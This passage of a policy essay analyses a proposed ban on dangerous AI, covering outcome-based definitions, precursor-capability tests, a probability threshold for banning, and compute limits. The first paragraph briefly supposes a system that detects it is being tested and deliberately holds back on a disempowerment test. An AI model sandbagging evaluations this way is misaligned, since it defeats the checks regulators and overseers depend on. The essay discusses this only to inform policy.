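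A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. A rule that defines what it forbids by the outcome cannot apply until the harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. The bill's second definition partly avoids this objection because it refers to an ability rather than an event. But testers can't safely check for that ability by asking a system to disempower humanity. Failure in a small simulation wouldn't show that the system would fail in the real world, particularly if it could tell that it was being tested and had a reason to hold back.

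That is the best argument for the list of precursor traits. Inspectors can test whether a model hacks into a practice network or helps a novice design a pathogen, and these tests do not require anyone to understand how a superintelligence would think. Nuclear treaties similarly control the material for a bomb before anyone assembles one.

A simple calculation explains why someone might want the list to be broad. Let $p$ be the probability that a system would escape human control, $B$ the cost of banning a harmless system and $M$ the cost of allowing a dangerous one. Banning is the better choice when

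$$pM > (1 - p)B, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{B}{B + M}.$$

If allowing a dangerous system is a thousand times worse than banning a harmless one, a ban makes sense whenever the probability $p$ that the system is dangerous is above about 0.1%. A researcher in OpenAI's safety team who supports the bill, quoted by Fortune, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Someone who takes the second possibility seriously will accept many bans on harmless systems.

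The calculation supports caution, but not necessarily a permanent ban. Few developers could show that the risk from an advanced system was below one in a thousand, so a rule with that threshold would cover nearly all of them. The benefits lost by banning a harmless system also grow each year the ban lasts, and Casar himself hopes that AI will produce "medical breakthroughs". A pause that ended when developers could demonstrate control would give much the same protection while losing fewer of those benefits, if somebody could judge whether they had demonstrated it.

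The bill's limit of $10^{25}$ operations is the easiest rule to apply, because a company knows how much computation it has bought, but it doesn't measure intelligence or danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same performance by two-thirds each year, a system that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would fall below the limit in just over two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also concedes that advances in AI development could make its proposal less effective.

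Danger also depends on things outside the system. A model that can break into most hospitals' computer networks this year may be unable to next year because the hospitals have updated their software. The model would then be less dangerous but no less intelligent. A program that could only design lethal viruses might be a greater threat than a system that outperformed every lawyer and novelist. A regulator has good reason to restrict the virus program first, but calling it a superintelligence would only make the word harder to use.
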